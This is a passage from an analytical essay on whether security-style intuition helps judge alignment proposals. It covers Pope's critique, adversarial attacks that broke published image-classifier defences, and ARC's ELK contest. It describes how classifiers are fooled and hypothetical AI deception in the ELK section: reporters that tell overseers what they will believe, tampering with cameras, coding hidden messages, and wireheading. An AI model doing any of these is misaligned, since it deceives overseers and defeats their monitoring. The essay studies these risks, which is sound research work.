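The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied people such as fire commanders who make good decisions quickly. They worked together to find out why they disagreed about expert intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that it deserves trust when the environment is regular enough that the signs an expert can see go with particular outcomes, and when the expert has had prolonged practice with feedback good enough to learn those signs. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide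 to whether an intuition is right.

One of their examples favours critics who can't explain their judgments. Experienced nurses in a unit for premature babies could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them carefully and identified the signs they were using, some of which were missing from the medical literature. The nurses had real tacit skill, but they also saw many babies and soon learned from the tests which ones had been ill.

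Cipher-breaking meets both conditions fairly well. Designs come in families with recurring weaknesses, and a cryptanalyst who thinks a design is weak can try to break it. She knows she was right if she recovers the key, but she learns much less if she fails, because the design may be sound or she may have missed the attack, as everyone did with the Rainbow signature scheme for 17 years. So her hunch that a cipher is weak probably deserves more trust than her hunch that it is safe.

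Code review is regular, since programmers repeat the same kinds of mistakes, but the feedback is patchy. A reviewer who misses a vulnerability may learn of it years later, or never. This may be why experience helped reviewers so little in the software experiments. Capture-the-flag contests give better feedback, but only on planted flaws.

In alignment, the answer depends on which systems the critic is judging. Researchers can test a method on today's models and often learn quickly whether a predicted failure occurs, so someone who does this for years could develop real intuition about how training goes wrong. They can't get such feedback on their judgments about systems much more capable than any that exist, and nobody knows whether the signs of failure in today's models will also accompany failure in those systems. Kahneman and Klein warned that professionals are often skilled at some parts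 of their work but not others, and don't know where the boundary lies. A critic with good intuitions about present models would face the same problem when judging future ones.

These conditions matter only when a critic can't give her reasons. None of the studies described here asked anyone to judge an alignment proposal, so support for trusting security experts' unexplained verdicts has to come by analogy from other tasks.

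Kahneman and Klein also retell a story about a physician in the early twentieth century who was very good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was giving them the disease, and the feedback he got was plentiful but misleading. A respected critic of alignment proposals could have a milder version of the same problem. If researchers abandon a proposal because she calls it hopeless, she will never see it succeed, and she may count it as a correct judgment.

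## Pope's 2023 objection that machine learning is not like computer security

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, thinks computer security is the wrong field to take lessons from. In early 2023 Yudkowsky told the hosts of the *Bankless* podcast that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope (2023) replied to the interview point by point in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* and estimated the chance of doom at around 5%. He took the security mindset to be the claim that intuitions from computer security are a good guide to how hard or valuable a line of alignment research will be, and he gave several reasons to doubt it.

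### Stitched networks and a parenting book

Pope's broadest reason was that most human work is unlike security. He argued that if the mindset helped with a wide range of problems, many more people would have practice in it. He asked readers to imagine a parenting book on how to prove that your children will have exactly the goals you intend. He argued that this would be a terrible way to raise a child, and that raising children is our only experience of shaping the values of a general intelligence.

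The argument from rarity is weak, because a habit can be both useful and rare, as Schneier and Yudkowsky believe this one is. The parenting example is better. A commenter who lived with three small children told Pope to look into childproofing, which applies the security mindset to a house, but admitted that it has little to do with children's values. The commenter's stronger reply was that children are born with ways of learning values from the people around them, which an AI system may not have.

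Pope also argued that machine learning has regularities of its own. Switching ciphers halfway through a message would go badly, but researchers can stitch two neural networks together without retraining either. They can usually double a network's size, change nothing else, and still train it successfully. Larger networks learn faster and are more robust, while larger programs are usually harder to secure. Pope compared the field to quantum mechanics, where intuitions about bouncing balls lead to wrong answers.

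These differences are real, and they are a reason not to apply Coral's dislike of unnecessary parts to machine learning. But they mostly concern a network's average performance. A network can tolerate careless changes by its builders and still fail on an input chosen to make it fail.

Pope's best argument was that alignment research usually has no opponent. If a security product blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers will switch to the ones that get through, and the product will soon block almost none. But if a training method produces an AI system with good values 99% of the time, gradient descent won't adapt to defeat it, so the method will work just as well the next time. Pope called such a method very close to a full solution and suggested that developers could handle the remaining 1% by training several systems and having them check one another.

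How closely machine learning resembles computer security depends on how bad a failure would be and how often developers take the risk. If they trained 50 powerful systems, each with an independent 1% chance of bad values, the chance that all 50 turned out well would be only about 60%. Cross-checking might improve those odds a great deal. Still, a method that rarely fails may not be good enough, even if nobody is trying to defeat it.

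One reader thought that Pope had misunderstood the term, because Schneier had used it to describe a habit, not to make a forecast about research. That is a fair account of Schneier, but Yudkowsky does make forecasts, including that every existing plan for surviving AGI will fail, so it is reasonable to ask how good his forecasts are.

Pope gave examples of Yudkowsky misjudging machine learning. In 2008 Yudkowsky mocked the hope that a neural network would be intelligent because it resembles the brain. Another reader replied that he was only rejecting the analogy, not ruling out intelligent networks. Later, in an argument with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky assumed that generative adversarial networks, a way to train image generators, had not worked on the first try. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, has said that they worked in less than a day. A commenter had heard rumours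 that other people tried similar ideas and failed, so Goodfellow may have been unusually good at getting them to work. One or two bad guesses are weak evidence about Yudkowsky's judgement, and we would need many such guesses, written down in advance, to learn a lot about it.

### Whether the system thinks back

The commenter who recommended childproofing also wrote the most thorough reply. They wrote that computer security differs from ordinary software engineering in that the system thinks back at its designers. They were frustrated that Pope saw malicious users as the only intelligent opponents, when AI research aims to build something intelligent that could itself be an opponent.

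Pope agreed that a misaligned AI system would be an intelligent adversary, and that the security mindset would be appropriate for dealing with one. But he denied that this makes today's research adversarial, because the laws that govern training are not an opponent and a possible future hostile system can't interfere with current work. He acknowledged that users try to trick chatbots, but said the chatbots aren't trying to trick themselves. He expected a system that knew it could be tricked, and didn't want to be, to take precautions.

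The commenter accepted that training itself is neutral. They described it as a search through possible programs for one that scores well on the developers' examples. Whether the result is an opponent depends on the examples and the scoring rule. The commenter thought that most choices would produce a system with the wrong goals, and that developers therefore need the security mindset when they make those choices, before training starts.

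Pope thought that researchers had already made enormous progress on this problem, mostly by starting with large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to generalise sensibly from limited instructions. He cited an experiment in which a language model called RoBERTa, when given more of this initial training, stopped relying on shortcuts in its examples and began to generalise from features of language.

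The two of them therefore agreed about what to do with a capable system that has the wrong goals, but disagreed about how often training would produce one. This is a factual question about neural networks that experience in computer security doesn't answer. Pope's evidence doesn't settle it either, since learning to generalise about language is very different from acquiring the right goals.

### Pace's bridge and his prison

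Ben Pace, a writer on LessWrong, had defended the comparison with security in late 2019, in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*. He was responding to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who had argued that people build useful things by understanding how they work, so a better understanding of AI should generally make it safer. Pace thought this was not enough if something much more powerful than you is trying to use your system for its own ends. He wrote that an AI system may be like a bridge that looks for its own weaknesses and hides them until it can collapse all at once.

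Pace illustrated the problem with a prison whose staff give the prisoners jobs. When the guards start watching office block 17, they can reward good work there and punish tunnelling. So the prisoners work hard in block 17 and dig their tunnel in block 18. The guards get more useful labour, but the prison is no more secure. Pace worried that the same would happen when researchers learn to understand parts of a neural network. They can already see every number in it, but any plotting could move to the parts they don't understand.

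The example is persuasive because we know that prisoners want to escape, but Pope and his commenter disagreed about whether an AI system would have any such wish. Pace was open that he was describing how things would look if he focused entirely on one of Christiano's scenarios, in which training happens to find systems that seek influence and keeps them because they score well. Christiano had written that he did not know how often this would happen.

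A commenter replied that developers should try to avoid creating a powerful opponent at all. The commenter suggested, for example, that AI systems might become very capable without having explicit goals, or that each generation of systems might help to align the next. The commenter granted that a detector for dangerous systems would need a very low failure rate, since a system that slipped through could become an opponent and be hard to correct, but said that nothing would be trying to fool the detector until then.

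Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky also wants to avoid building the opponent, but thinks this is very hard and takes a security mindset, because any powerful enough search will find loopholes, even without hostility. Yudkowsky makes this argument about optimisation pressure in his dialogues. The first commenter was more hopeful. They expected future systems to learn human common sense and caution, which would steer them away from strange extremes, and smaller failures to come first, so that researchers could learn from them.

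They added that all of this assumed gradual progress, and that they would be much less optimistic if they expected a sudden jump in AI capabilities. So the dispute also depends on how quickly AI systems improve, which experience in computer security does not help predict.

### A security engineer's twenty years

An engineer who had attacked and defended computer systems for a living since September 2000 made a different case for carry-over. *Security Mindset*, a 2022 post subtitled "Lessons from 20+ years of Software Security Failures", is mostly about what the engineer had seen work. For each new feature, the engineer asked developers for three "abuser stories", each describing a way that somebody might misuse it. What if a customer tries to pay −$100? (Most of Braz and colleagues' reviewers missed a flaw much like this.)

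The engineer also tested one organisation's website every year, and every year reported the same hole, which let an attacker run code in other users' browsers. The organisation kept writing more complicated filters to block the latest attack, when the proper solution was to encode users' input before displaying it so that browsers would not run it as code. In Yudkowsky's terms, the filters would be ordinary paranoia and the encoding deep security. But the engineer thought people should list attacks anyway, because the software industry needed many examples before it understood the real fix. Alignment researchers may have to imagine their examples, since the first real example could be fatal.

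The engineer agreed with Schneier that the mindset is rare, having found it difficult to cultivate in most software engineers. One or two "champions" on a team were enough to make a big difference, but the most reliable predictor of security defects in an organisation was how strongly its leaders supported security work, including through pay and threats of dismissal. Some of the apparent shortage of talent may therefore come from people lacking reasons to use it, as with the reviewers who found a famous flaw only after a warning.

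The engineer argued that even after decades of experience, probably only a few substantial programs could get through a year of million-dollar rewards for finding holes. Alignment is much harder than software security, so by this argument we should expect to fail at it. Pope's objection applies here. The other programs would fail because the money attracts clever people to search for holes, so the comparison works only if something is searching for holes in alignment too.

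The engineer could not say what chain of events would lead to a catastrophe, and admitted to relying on an intuition built over 20 years of watching people get software wrong. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, that intuition deserves trust about web applications, where the engineer kept finding out which defences had failed, but much less about the goals of advanced AI systems.

### Defences that hid the slope

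Everyone agrees that one part of machine learning, adversarial machine learning, involves an opponent. In a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini showed a photograph of a tabby cat that an image classifier recognised correctly. He then showed a version with tiny changes that looked the same, and the classifier was 99% confident that it was guacamole.

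An attacker makes such an "adversarial example" with the same method that trained the network. Training changes the network's internal numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors. The attacker instead changes the picture a little at a time, following the gradient, which is the direction that increases the network's errors. A rule limits the change, for instance to at most 8 steps out of 256 in any pixel's brightness.

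Pope's objection doesn't cover these attacks, because he accepted that users can be opponents. But the attacks show whether security people can find flaws in machine-learning systems at all.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to resist an attacker who knows everything about the network. Seven relied on making the slope useless, by adding a step that has no slope, using random changes, or running a calculation so long that the slope vanishes or explodes. Attacks that follow the slope then fail, but the misleading pictures still exist. Athalye and colleagues found them by replacing the awkward step with a smooth approximation, or by averaging over the randomness. They defeated six of these seven defences completely and the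 other partially.

| Defence | Accuracy in its designers' test | Accuracy after the new attack | Why the designers' test was too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (recodes each pixel as ones and zeros) plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Used a weaker search, made for the recoded pixels |
| Random resizing and padding | 33% | 0% | Tried a few fixed random patterns and dismissed a wider attack as "computationally impossible" |
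| PixelDefend (cleans up the picture first) | 46% | 9% | Dismissed an attack on the whole system as too hard to compute |

The designers had reasoned that no attack could work because their own attacks had failed. In Yudkowsky's terms, their safety story contained an assumption they had not noticed. With thermometer encoding, pictures made to fool a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while an attacker with full access could reduce it only to 80%. Extra knowledge can't make an attacker weaker, so these figures were a warning that the full-access test was flawed.

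The two defences that held up both used adversarial training, which means training the network to classify adversarial examples correctly. The better one, by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, was still right about 47% of the time under attack. The other's reported accuracy under attack was much lower, but Athalye and colleagues could not reduce it further.

After 2018, nearly all designers tested their defences with "adaptive" attacks, ones made for the particular defence, which almost nobody had done in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still got past all 13 defences they chose from leading conferences. They used only well-known tools, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Many designers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. One defence hid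 the slope on purpose, two years after the paper that explained why this doesn't work. Twelve of the 13 teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply.

This record gives some support to the idea that the skill is tacit. Athalye and colleagues had listed five warning signs of a hidden slope, such as random guessing that finds bad pictures when following the slope doesn't. They cautioned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a conclusive test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does miss some cases. Tramèr and colleagues also insisted that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. Yet they wrote down their first suspicions about every defence and how they tested those suspicions, and published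 code that anyone can run. They could explain their verdicts even if they couldn't turn the skill into a checklist.

Together, the two studies defeated 20 of 22 defences, counting the partial success. A critic who had dismissed all 22 without reading them would have been right about 20, so predicting failure without explaining it would have shown almost no skill. The skill was in building working attacks and recognising which two defences held up.

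The people who broke these defences also knew machine learning very well. Carlini, who worked on both studies, calls himself "a computer security person", but Mądry, whose defence survived in 2018, co-wrote the 2020 paper. This fits the studies of transfer, in which an adversarial habit seemed to help people who already knew the field. Their success is some of the best evidence that skill in computer security carries over to machine learning, though we don't know how many security people tried and failed.

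The problem is still unsolved. According to the summary in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still protects against attacks, but it works poorly for large models and makes them less accurate on ordinary pictures. Defences with mathematical guarantees usually cover only the smallest of the changes that people can't see.

### Carlini's warning

Carlini began his talk, given around 2024, by saying he was probably one of the people in the room who knew least about alignment. He offered his own field as a "cautionary tale", because researchers had written about 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in ten years and made very limited progress.

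Carlini demonstrated this with a defence from that year's papers at a leading security conference. The network was right 92% of the time on ordinary pictures. When he ran the designers' own attack, its accuracy rose to 100% on the pictures tested, although an attack should lower accuracy. He reasoned that going the opposite way along the slope should hurt the network. He changed one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

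He was worried because this ought to be the easy case. Testing an image classifier is more or less a matter of following a gradient, which can't find all the bugs in an ordinary program. He said he could tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier worked, but he didn't think anyone knew how to do the same for a language model. Even the goal is hard to define, since there is no formula for deciding when an answer counts as instructions for building a bomb. In 2025, researchers found that most of the published language-model defences they tested also failed against attackers who adapted to them.

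Carlini also gave a reason to imagine an opponent when there isn't one. If someone trying to make a model misbehave can't do it, then it won't happen by chance either. This is a good argument, but it applies only when the attacker fails. An attacker's success shows that a bad input exists, not that the model will ever encounter it in ordinary use or seek it out. Pope made a similar point about people. He wrote that enough pain or exhaustion could make anyone act badly, but that this doesn't mean everyone has bad values.

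The record of attacks on image classifiers supports trusting people like Carlini when they say that someone can defeat a model's safeguards, especially if they can show how. It doesn't show that they can foresee what an advanced AI system would want, because an image classifier has no plans to conceal and breaking one gives no practice in predicting what goals training will produce.

Carlini and Pope agreed more about what to do next than their attitudes to security suggest. Carlini advised his audience to make sure that solving adversarial examples isn't part of their problem, "because if it is, you're going to lose." Pope thought it was probably impossible to make a system secure against every hostile intelligence, and wanted researchers to look for methods that don't create a hostile intelligence.

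## A 2022 contest in which objections to alignment proposals had to be stated

Carlini could run an attack to show that a defence didn't work. Critics of plans for AI systems that don't exist yet can't do that, so they have to rely on written arguments. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, ran a contest that gave those arguments a fixed form. Entrants proposed solutions to one alignment problem, and ARC checked each proposal against a published list of situations in which earlier ideas would fail.

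### The diamond and the camera

The problem comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which explains it with an imaginary building called the SmartVault. An AI system protects a diamond there by operating many sensors and machines. The owner can see the diamond through a camera but doesn't understand most of what the machines do.

The system includes a predictor, a neural network that takes the video so far and a possible series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch some of these predicted videos and rate them. The system learns to predict the ratings, then searches for the actions whose video would get the best rating.

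But some actions would replace the diamond with a fake, or put a picture of it in front of the camera. The resulting videos look as good as any others, so the search may choose one. To predict such a video correctly, the predictor has to take the trick into account, so in a loose sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting an AI system to report facts like this.

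An obvious approach is to add a second part to the network, called the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's internal calculations. People can supply correct answers only for events they understand, so the developers would train the reporter on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They would then hope that it also answered hard questions truthfully.

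Christiano and colleagues thought this might work, but they described two reporters that would do equally well in training:

- The *direct translator* takes what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator checks whether the diamond is at a point inside the vault.
- The *human simulator* looks only at the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

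The translator's and the simulator's answers are the same whenever people can tell what happened, which is true of every training example. If a theft leaves no trace on the video, the translator's answer is that the diamond is gone and the simulator's is that it is safe. Training therefore gives no reason to expect the translator rather than the simulator. If the people who labelled the examples made mistakes, training would favour the simulator, because it would copy those mistakes.

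### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues found this flaw with a method they describe as a game between a builder and a breaker, though one researcher can play both parts. Each round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training method.
2. The breaker describes a test case, meaning a way that the AI system and the world might be.
3. The builder describes the reporter he hopes to get in that case.
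4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce.
5. The builder can argue that her case is impossible, for instance by asking for more details until they contradict one another.

If he succeeds, she has to find another case. If he fails, he has to change his method.

The breaker also has to show that the system understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it knows the right answer. The breaker can use the example of a robber who swaps the diamond for a fake and leaves with the real one, but not that of someone who replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years, because people could reasonably disagree about whether it is still the same diamond. Both players can be vague to save time, as mathematicians are in informal proofs, but they must be able to fill in the details if asked.

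After the human simulator defeats his first method, the builder tries better training data. A trusted person now operates the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and answers the training questions. Suppose the camera's software has 100 vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that all is well. Because the operator knows what he did, a reporter that imitated the observer would now give wrong answers in training, while the direct translator would give the right ones.

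The breaker responds with a better simulator that checks for all 100 vulnerabilities, so it detects number 9 and gives the correct answer. If a trick fools the predictor too, the translator will also be wrong, so the training data still don't favour the translator. Later, the system running the vault finds an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows. The simulator has only human knowledge, so it reports that the diamond is safe.

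The builder then suggests using AI assistants to teach people more about the world, so that people can recognise such attacks. The breaker replies that training a network to predict something may be much easier than getting people to understand it. The predictor could therefore have learned things that the assistants can't explain without far more computation. The builder tries several more methods, including penalties for reporters that are complicated or slow, and the breaker finds a counterexample to each.

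These exchanges resemble Coral's advice to write down the safety story, because each of the breaker's cases exposes an assumption the builder had not stated. Christiano and colleagues noted that their method was related to one Yudkowsky described in 2015. They said they were more willing to consider "weird" cases, meaning possible but unlikely ones, and did not claim that anyone needs their method to align powerful AI.

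### The 197 proposals

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022). It listed features of the cases it had used against proposals so far, such as a predictor far more complicated than any human model of the world, and tampering that nobody could ever detect. A proposal won at least $5,000 if ARC needed something new to defeat it. ARC offered $50,000 for a proposal it hadn't considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to defeat.

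It also gave breakers a general tip, to suppose that "you get what you train for." If the training method rewards some score, the breaker should imagine a system that does whatever raises that score.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reports in *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that it awarded $70,000 after judging the first 30 proposals, from 25 people. By the end of the contest, it had received 197. ARC's *ELK prize results* (2022) lists 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. So about 28% of the proposals won a prize or honourable mention, but none won the $50,000 prize.

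ARC sorted the proposals into families, according to the cases that defeated them, and these covered about 90% of the entries. Some of the main ones were:

| Entrants' idea | Case that defeated it | Best award |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with what is really happening | The reporter picks, at random, a story that fits the video | Honourable mention |
| Penalise a reporter that another model could use to predict people's beliefs | A human simulator so scrambled that no other model can use it | Honourable mention |
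| Reward answers that are useful to another AI system | The reporter passes information in code, through its answers about things nobody can check | Prize |
| Penalise answers that change abruptly | The predictor's own internal state changes abruptly | Prize |
| Let the reporter use only a few of the predictor's calculations | It takes fewer calculations to find out what people will believe than what is true | Prize |
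| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A stronger predictor starts to work in a new way, which is easier to handle by simulating people | Prize |

Sam Marks, who won $20,000, proposed that training penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world has changed only a little. Suppose a robber steals the diamond while raising a screen that shows a film of the room with the diamond still in it. He repeats the theft many times and takes half as long to raise the screen each time. The camera catches the screen going up in the first nine thefts, but in the tenth it goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost identical, so the direct translator's answers about them would be too. The human simulator would report nine thefts and then report that the diamond was safe, so it would be penalised.

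But the training process can't measure how much the world has changed. It can only compare the predictor's internal states, and ARC objected that these may not change smoothly. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" changes a sentence slightly but greatly changes the world it describes. The direct translator would then have to change its answers abruptly, so the human simulator could look smoother. ARC considered making the predictor use smoother internal states, but neither it nor the entrants found a version that worked.

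### How much of the skill fits on paper

ARC found a flaw in almost 200 proposals and could say what the flaw was in most of them. This is evidence against Yudkowsky's view that such flaw-finding is hard to put into words, at least for a problem as narrow as ELK. The same counterexample often defeated proposals that looked quite different. For example, two proposals about testing a reporter with many predictors failed because of the same scrambled simulator as the proposals about predicting people's beliefs. A short list of known flaws can rule out many proposals if people keep having the same ideas, and most entrants suggested approaches that ARC had already considered. ARC admitted that it had "underestimated how much convergence there would be".

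ARC also wanted the contest to teach people its method. Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker who sat on ARC's board, estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would have won $15,000 if he had been eligible. But Christiano and colleagues had given him special thanks in their report, so he may have had a head start. Nobody recorded how much experience the other entrants had, or how many people read the report and gave up.

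A bigger problem with treating the contest as evidence about teaching is that entrants mostly proposed solutions, while ARC raised most of the objections. Winners had shown that they could check their own ideas against a list of known flaws, much as students do with the STRIDE checklist. That is useful, but it differs from finding a flaw that nobody has listed. ARC said that several submissions contained "perspectives, tricks, or counterexamples" that it had not seen, but did not say how many were counterexamples.

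ARC also left some of its own judgement unstated. Some proposals rewarded a reporter for being useful to another AI system. A reporter could pass that system a coded message through its choice of words. ARC thought this was almost always possible, so proposals with that flaw got only an honourable mention. A reporter could also encode the message in its answers about, say, the far side of the Moon, which no evidence in the vault could contradict. ARC thought realistic versions of this relied on a substantial extra assumption, so proposals that failed only for this reason won prizes. ARC explained both decisions but gave no general rule for deciding when an assumption is substantial, and it acknowledged "many fuzzy judgment calls", slightly inconsistent standards and, no doubt, plenty of mistakes.

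The organisers could therefore put the flaws into words more easily than their sense of how far-fetched each flaw was.

### Conceivable failures

The breaker wins if her case is possible, however unlikely it is. Christiano (2021) explained in *My research methodology* why he wanted such a demanding test. Most ways of avoiding dangerous AI depend on facts about what neural networks learn, and he hoped to find a method that would work whatever those facts are. It is also faster to think of one way a method could fail than to find out what it does in practice. He thought there was a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which nobody could think of a plausible failure. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that ELK has a solution.

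A method that loses the game might still work, because a plausible failure is enough to defeat it. Christiano thought that a system trained on human ratings of predicted videos would "pretty likely" end up tampering with the cameras eventually. He called this far from certain but rejected the method anyway. A single practical attack refutes the claim that a cipher resists all such attacks, but one plausible failure doesn't refute the claim that a training method will probably produce an honest reporter.

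This also makes the breaker's record hard to interpret. When the contest opened, ARC could describe a failure for every method it had thought of. That may mean that ELK is a very hard problem or that the test is very hard to pass.

Writing a case down lets other people check whether it makes sense. In one of Christiano's stories, an AI system simulates the world in terms of atoms, and nobody can find the things people care about among the atoms. He realised that the story was impossible, because the system's own computer is part of that world and can't simulate itself in such detail. He replaced it with one in which the system reasons more roughly, but still in terms unfamiliar to people. A careful reader could find the error in the original story without a working machine, as with Chen's quantum algorithm. But no experiment could test the new story, because it was about systems much more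 capable than those of 2021.

Researchers also rarely learn who was right, because they tend to drop a method that fails on paper. (Whether anyone can score a critic fairly in these conditions is a separate dispute.)

### Demski's defence

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who won one of ARC's prizes, called the game "a good way to understand Eliezer's notion of security mindset". Demski (2022) argued in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that readers often mistake the breaker's cases for predictions. For example, they might think researchers are confident that AI systems will engage in "wireheading", which means taking control of the signal that rewards them. Demski argued that rewards can't rule this out, because a system that wants what its developers want and a system that wants the reward signal can behave identically in training. If a builder's plan relied on wireheading, the breaker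 would ask what happens if the system doesn't do it.

Demski saw the players as partners who guard against different mistakes, the builder against rejecting good plans and the breaker against accepting bad ones. He thought they could play without assuming the worst. The builder need only claim that his plan will probably work, and if the breaker's case seems unlikely, he writes down the assumption that makes it unlikely. The breaker can then question the assumption, or point out that her case is one of many. If twenty independent cases each have a 2% chance of happening, there is about a one in three chance that at least one will.

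This version addresses much of the complaint about far-fetched failures, but the players have to estimate the probabilities, and the game gives them no way to check their estimates.

In a footnote, Demski considered a breaker who vaguely senses that a whole plan is doomed but can find only minor technical flaws. He advised her to raise those flaws. The builder benefits from the objections even if her feeling is wrong, and if it is right, she will rule out one version of the plan after another, which he called "a fine type of progress, even if slow." On this approach, the breaker's unexplained feeling is a good reason for her to keep looking, but the builder need not give up until she finds something.

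One commenter feared that the game leads researchers to treat each speculative danger as real, until they explore only a tiny and contorted set of solutions. The commenter imagined a model that has learned by prediction and imitation and is then rewarded for approaching a diamond. It might come to value diamonds or the reward. The commenter thought that this depends on details of training that researchers can investigate now, but that people who play the game tend to conclude that simple rewards won't work and move on.

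Demski replied that the builder can make this argument within the game and, if an assumption is testable, can test it as the next move. The commenter agreed that the criticism applied to how people usually play, not to the ideal version. But Demski admitted he was biased against such experiments, since he didn't see how to generalise with confidence from today's models to far more capable ones. He compared this to judging the land beyond the next hill by looking only at this side. As in Pope's argument with his commenter, the two still disagreed about how neural networks learn.

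### What became of ELK

Christiano and colleagues had hoped to be well on the way to either a solution or an understanding of why the problem is hard by the end of 2022. Christiano gave a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change their whole picture. ARC kept working on ELK after the contest but took a different route. Its paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* is about how to reason by treating things as unrelated until there is evidence of a connection. ARC said this open problem was central to its approach to ELK.

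ARC later described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability (working out how a network computes its answers) with formal verification (proving that a program does what it should). According to a summary of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, ARC has moved away from the approaches in the 2021 report. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano announced that he was back as executive director and would focus on finding explanations of how networks behave and using them to detect misalignment. He called this an ambitious bet. In the vault example, such an explanation might reveal whether the predictor expects the camera to show a diamond because one is there or because something has fooled the camera.

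ARC's change of direction doesn't confirm that its objections to the older approaches were right, because the same people described the failures and decided which approaches to pursue.

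## The charge that the claim cannot be tested

ARC wrote down the failures it saw, so entrants could argue with them. Other critics of alignment proposals give people less to argue with, and their opponents often call their verdicts "unfalsifiable", meaning that no observation could show them to be wrong. The word covers three different complaints:

- the critic names no specific failure;
- nothing short of a catastrophe would count against her;
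- she takes disagreement as a sign that the other person lacks the skill.

A critic can do one of these things without doing the others. Yudkowsky named dozens of specific failures in *AGI Ruin*, for example, but he also wrote that finding his mistakes would take the same ability he had used to write the list.

### Why a flaw is easier to show than safety

Someone who says a proposal has a flaw can prove it by producing the flaw, as Beullens did with Rainbow. Failing to find a flaw doesn't refute the claim, since cryptanalysts had searched Rainbow for 17 years without finding that one. No number of failed attacks can prove that a proposal is safe, but one flaw, found at any time, refutes it. So a person who calls every proposal flawed runs no risk of being proved wrong, unlike a person who calls one safe.

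Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, examined this problem in computer security. His paper *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) begins with predictions that have no date. "Someone will guess this six-character password" may come true tomorrow, but it can never turn out false, because someone could still guess it later. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble, but someone who thinks such passwords are unsafe can say he has been lucky so far.

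His main argument is about advice of the form "you need X to be secure". To refute it, someone would have to find a system that lacks X and is secure. But nobody can observe that a system is secure, only that nothing bad has happened to it yet. By contrast, one successful attack on a system with X refutes the claim that "X is enough to make you secure". The list of things people are told they need can therefore grow after each new attack, while no observation can remove anything from it.

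Password rules can be impossible to follow. Using a different random password for every account stops a thief who steals one from using it elsewhere. But someone with 100 accounts and 40 bits of entropy in each password would have to remember about 4,525 random bits, including which password goes with which account. Herley compares this to memorising 1,362 digits of pi.

Schneier called Herley's paper interesting in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), a post on his blog Schneier on Security. In slides for a talk of the same name (2016), Herley notes that Schneier changed his mind within a week in 2009 about whether websites should hide a password while the user types it. Schneier popularised the security mindset, but he could not settle this simple question by thinking like an attacker. Herley also cites a survey of 231 security experts who disagreed widely about which advice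 to ordinary users matters most.

The strongest claims about the security mindset have the form that Herley warns about. Coral says that people who don't worry about failure without prompting cannot do security at all. To refute the same claim about alignment, someone would have to point to a safe and very powerful AI system built by people without the mindset, and nobody could observe that it was safe. (The critic who cited PayPal against Coral avoided the difficulty by counting a company's survival as success, since anyone can observe that.)

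Alignment critics could also end up with an impossible list of rules. Each failure they imagine adds a condition that a proposal has to meet, and experiments on present models can't remove any condition as long as the critics hold that future systems will be different. If some conditions are unnecessary, a critic might decide that alignment is hopeless only because no proposal can meet them all, just as a person with 100 accounts might decide that safe passwords are impossible because they can't follow every password rule. This doesn't show that alignment critics have made this mistake, but it would be hard to notice if they had.

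Herley wanted anyone who recommends a measure to name the conditions under which it should make a visible difference. Lifeboats, for example, make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks, so we can check whether they save lives by looking at ships that sank. He did not conclude that untestable advice is bad advice.

The conditions have to be definite. Herley's example of an indefinite condition is "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", because if no attack succeeds, one can always say that the attacker wasn't motivated enough. Alignment writers often say "a sufficiently intelligent system", which has the same problem unless they also say how intelligent and how anyone would measure it. Herley also thought it empty to say that something bad *can* happen, since that is true of everything nobody has proved impossible, and ARC's breaker wins with claims of this kind.

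Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, found that almost everyone wants security research to be more scientific, but there is little agreement on what that would mean.

### "Proof of concept or get out"

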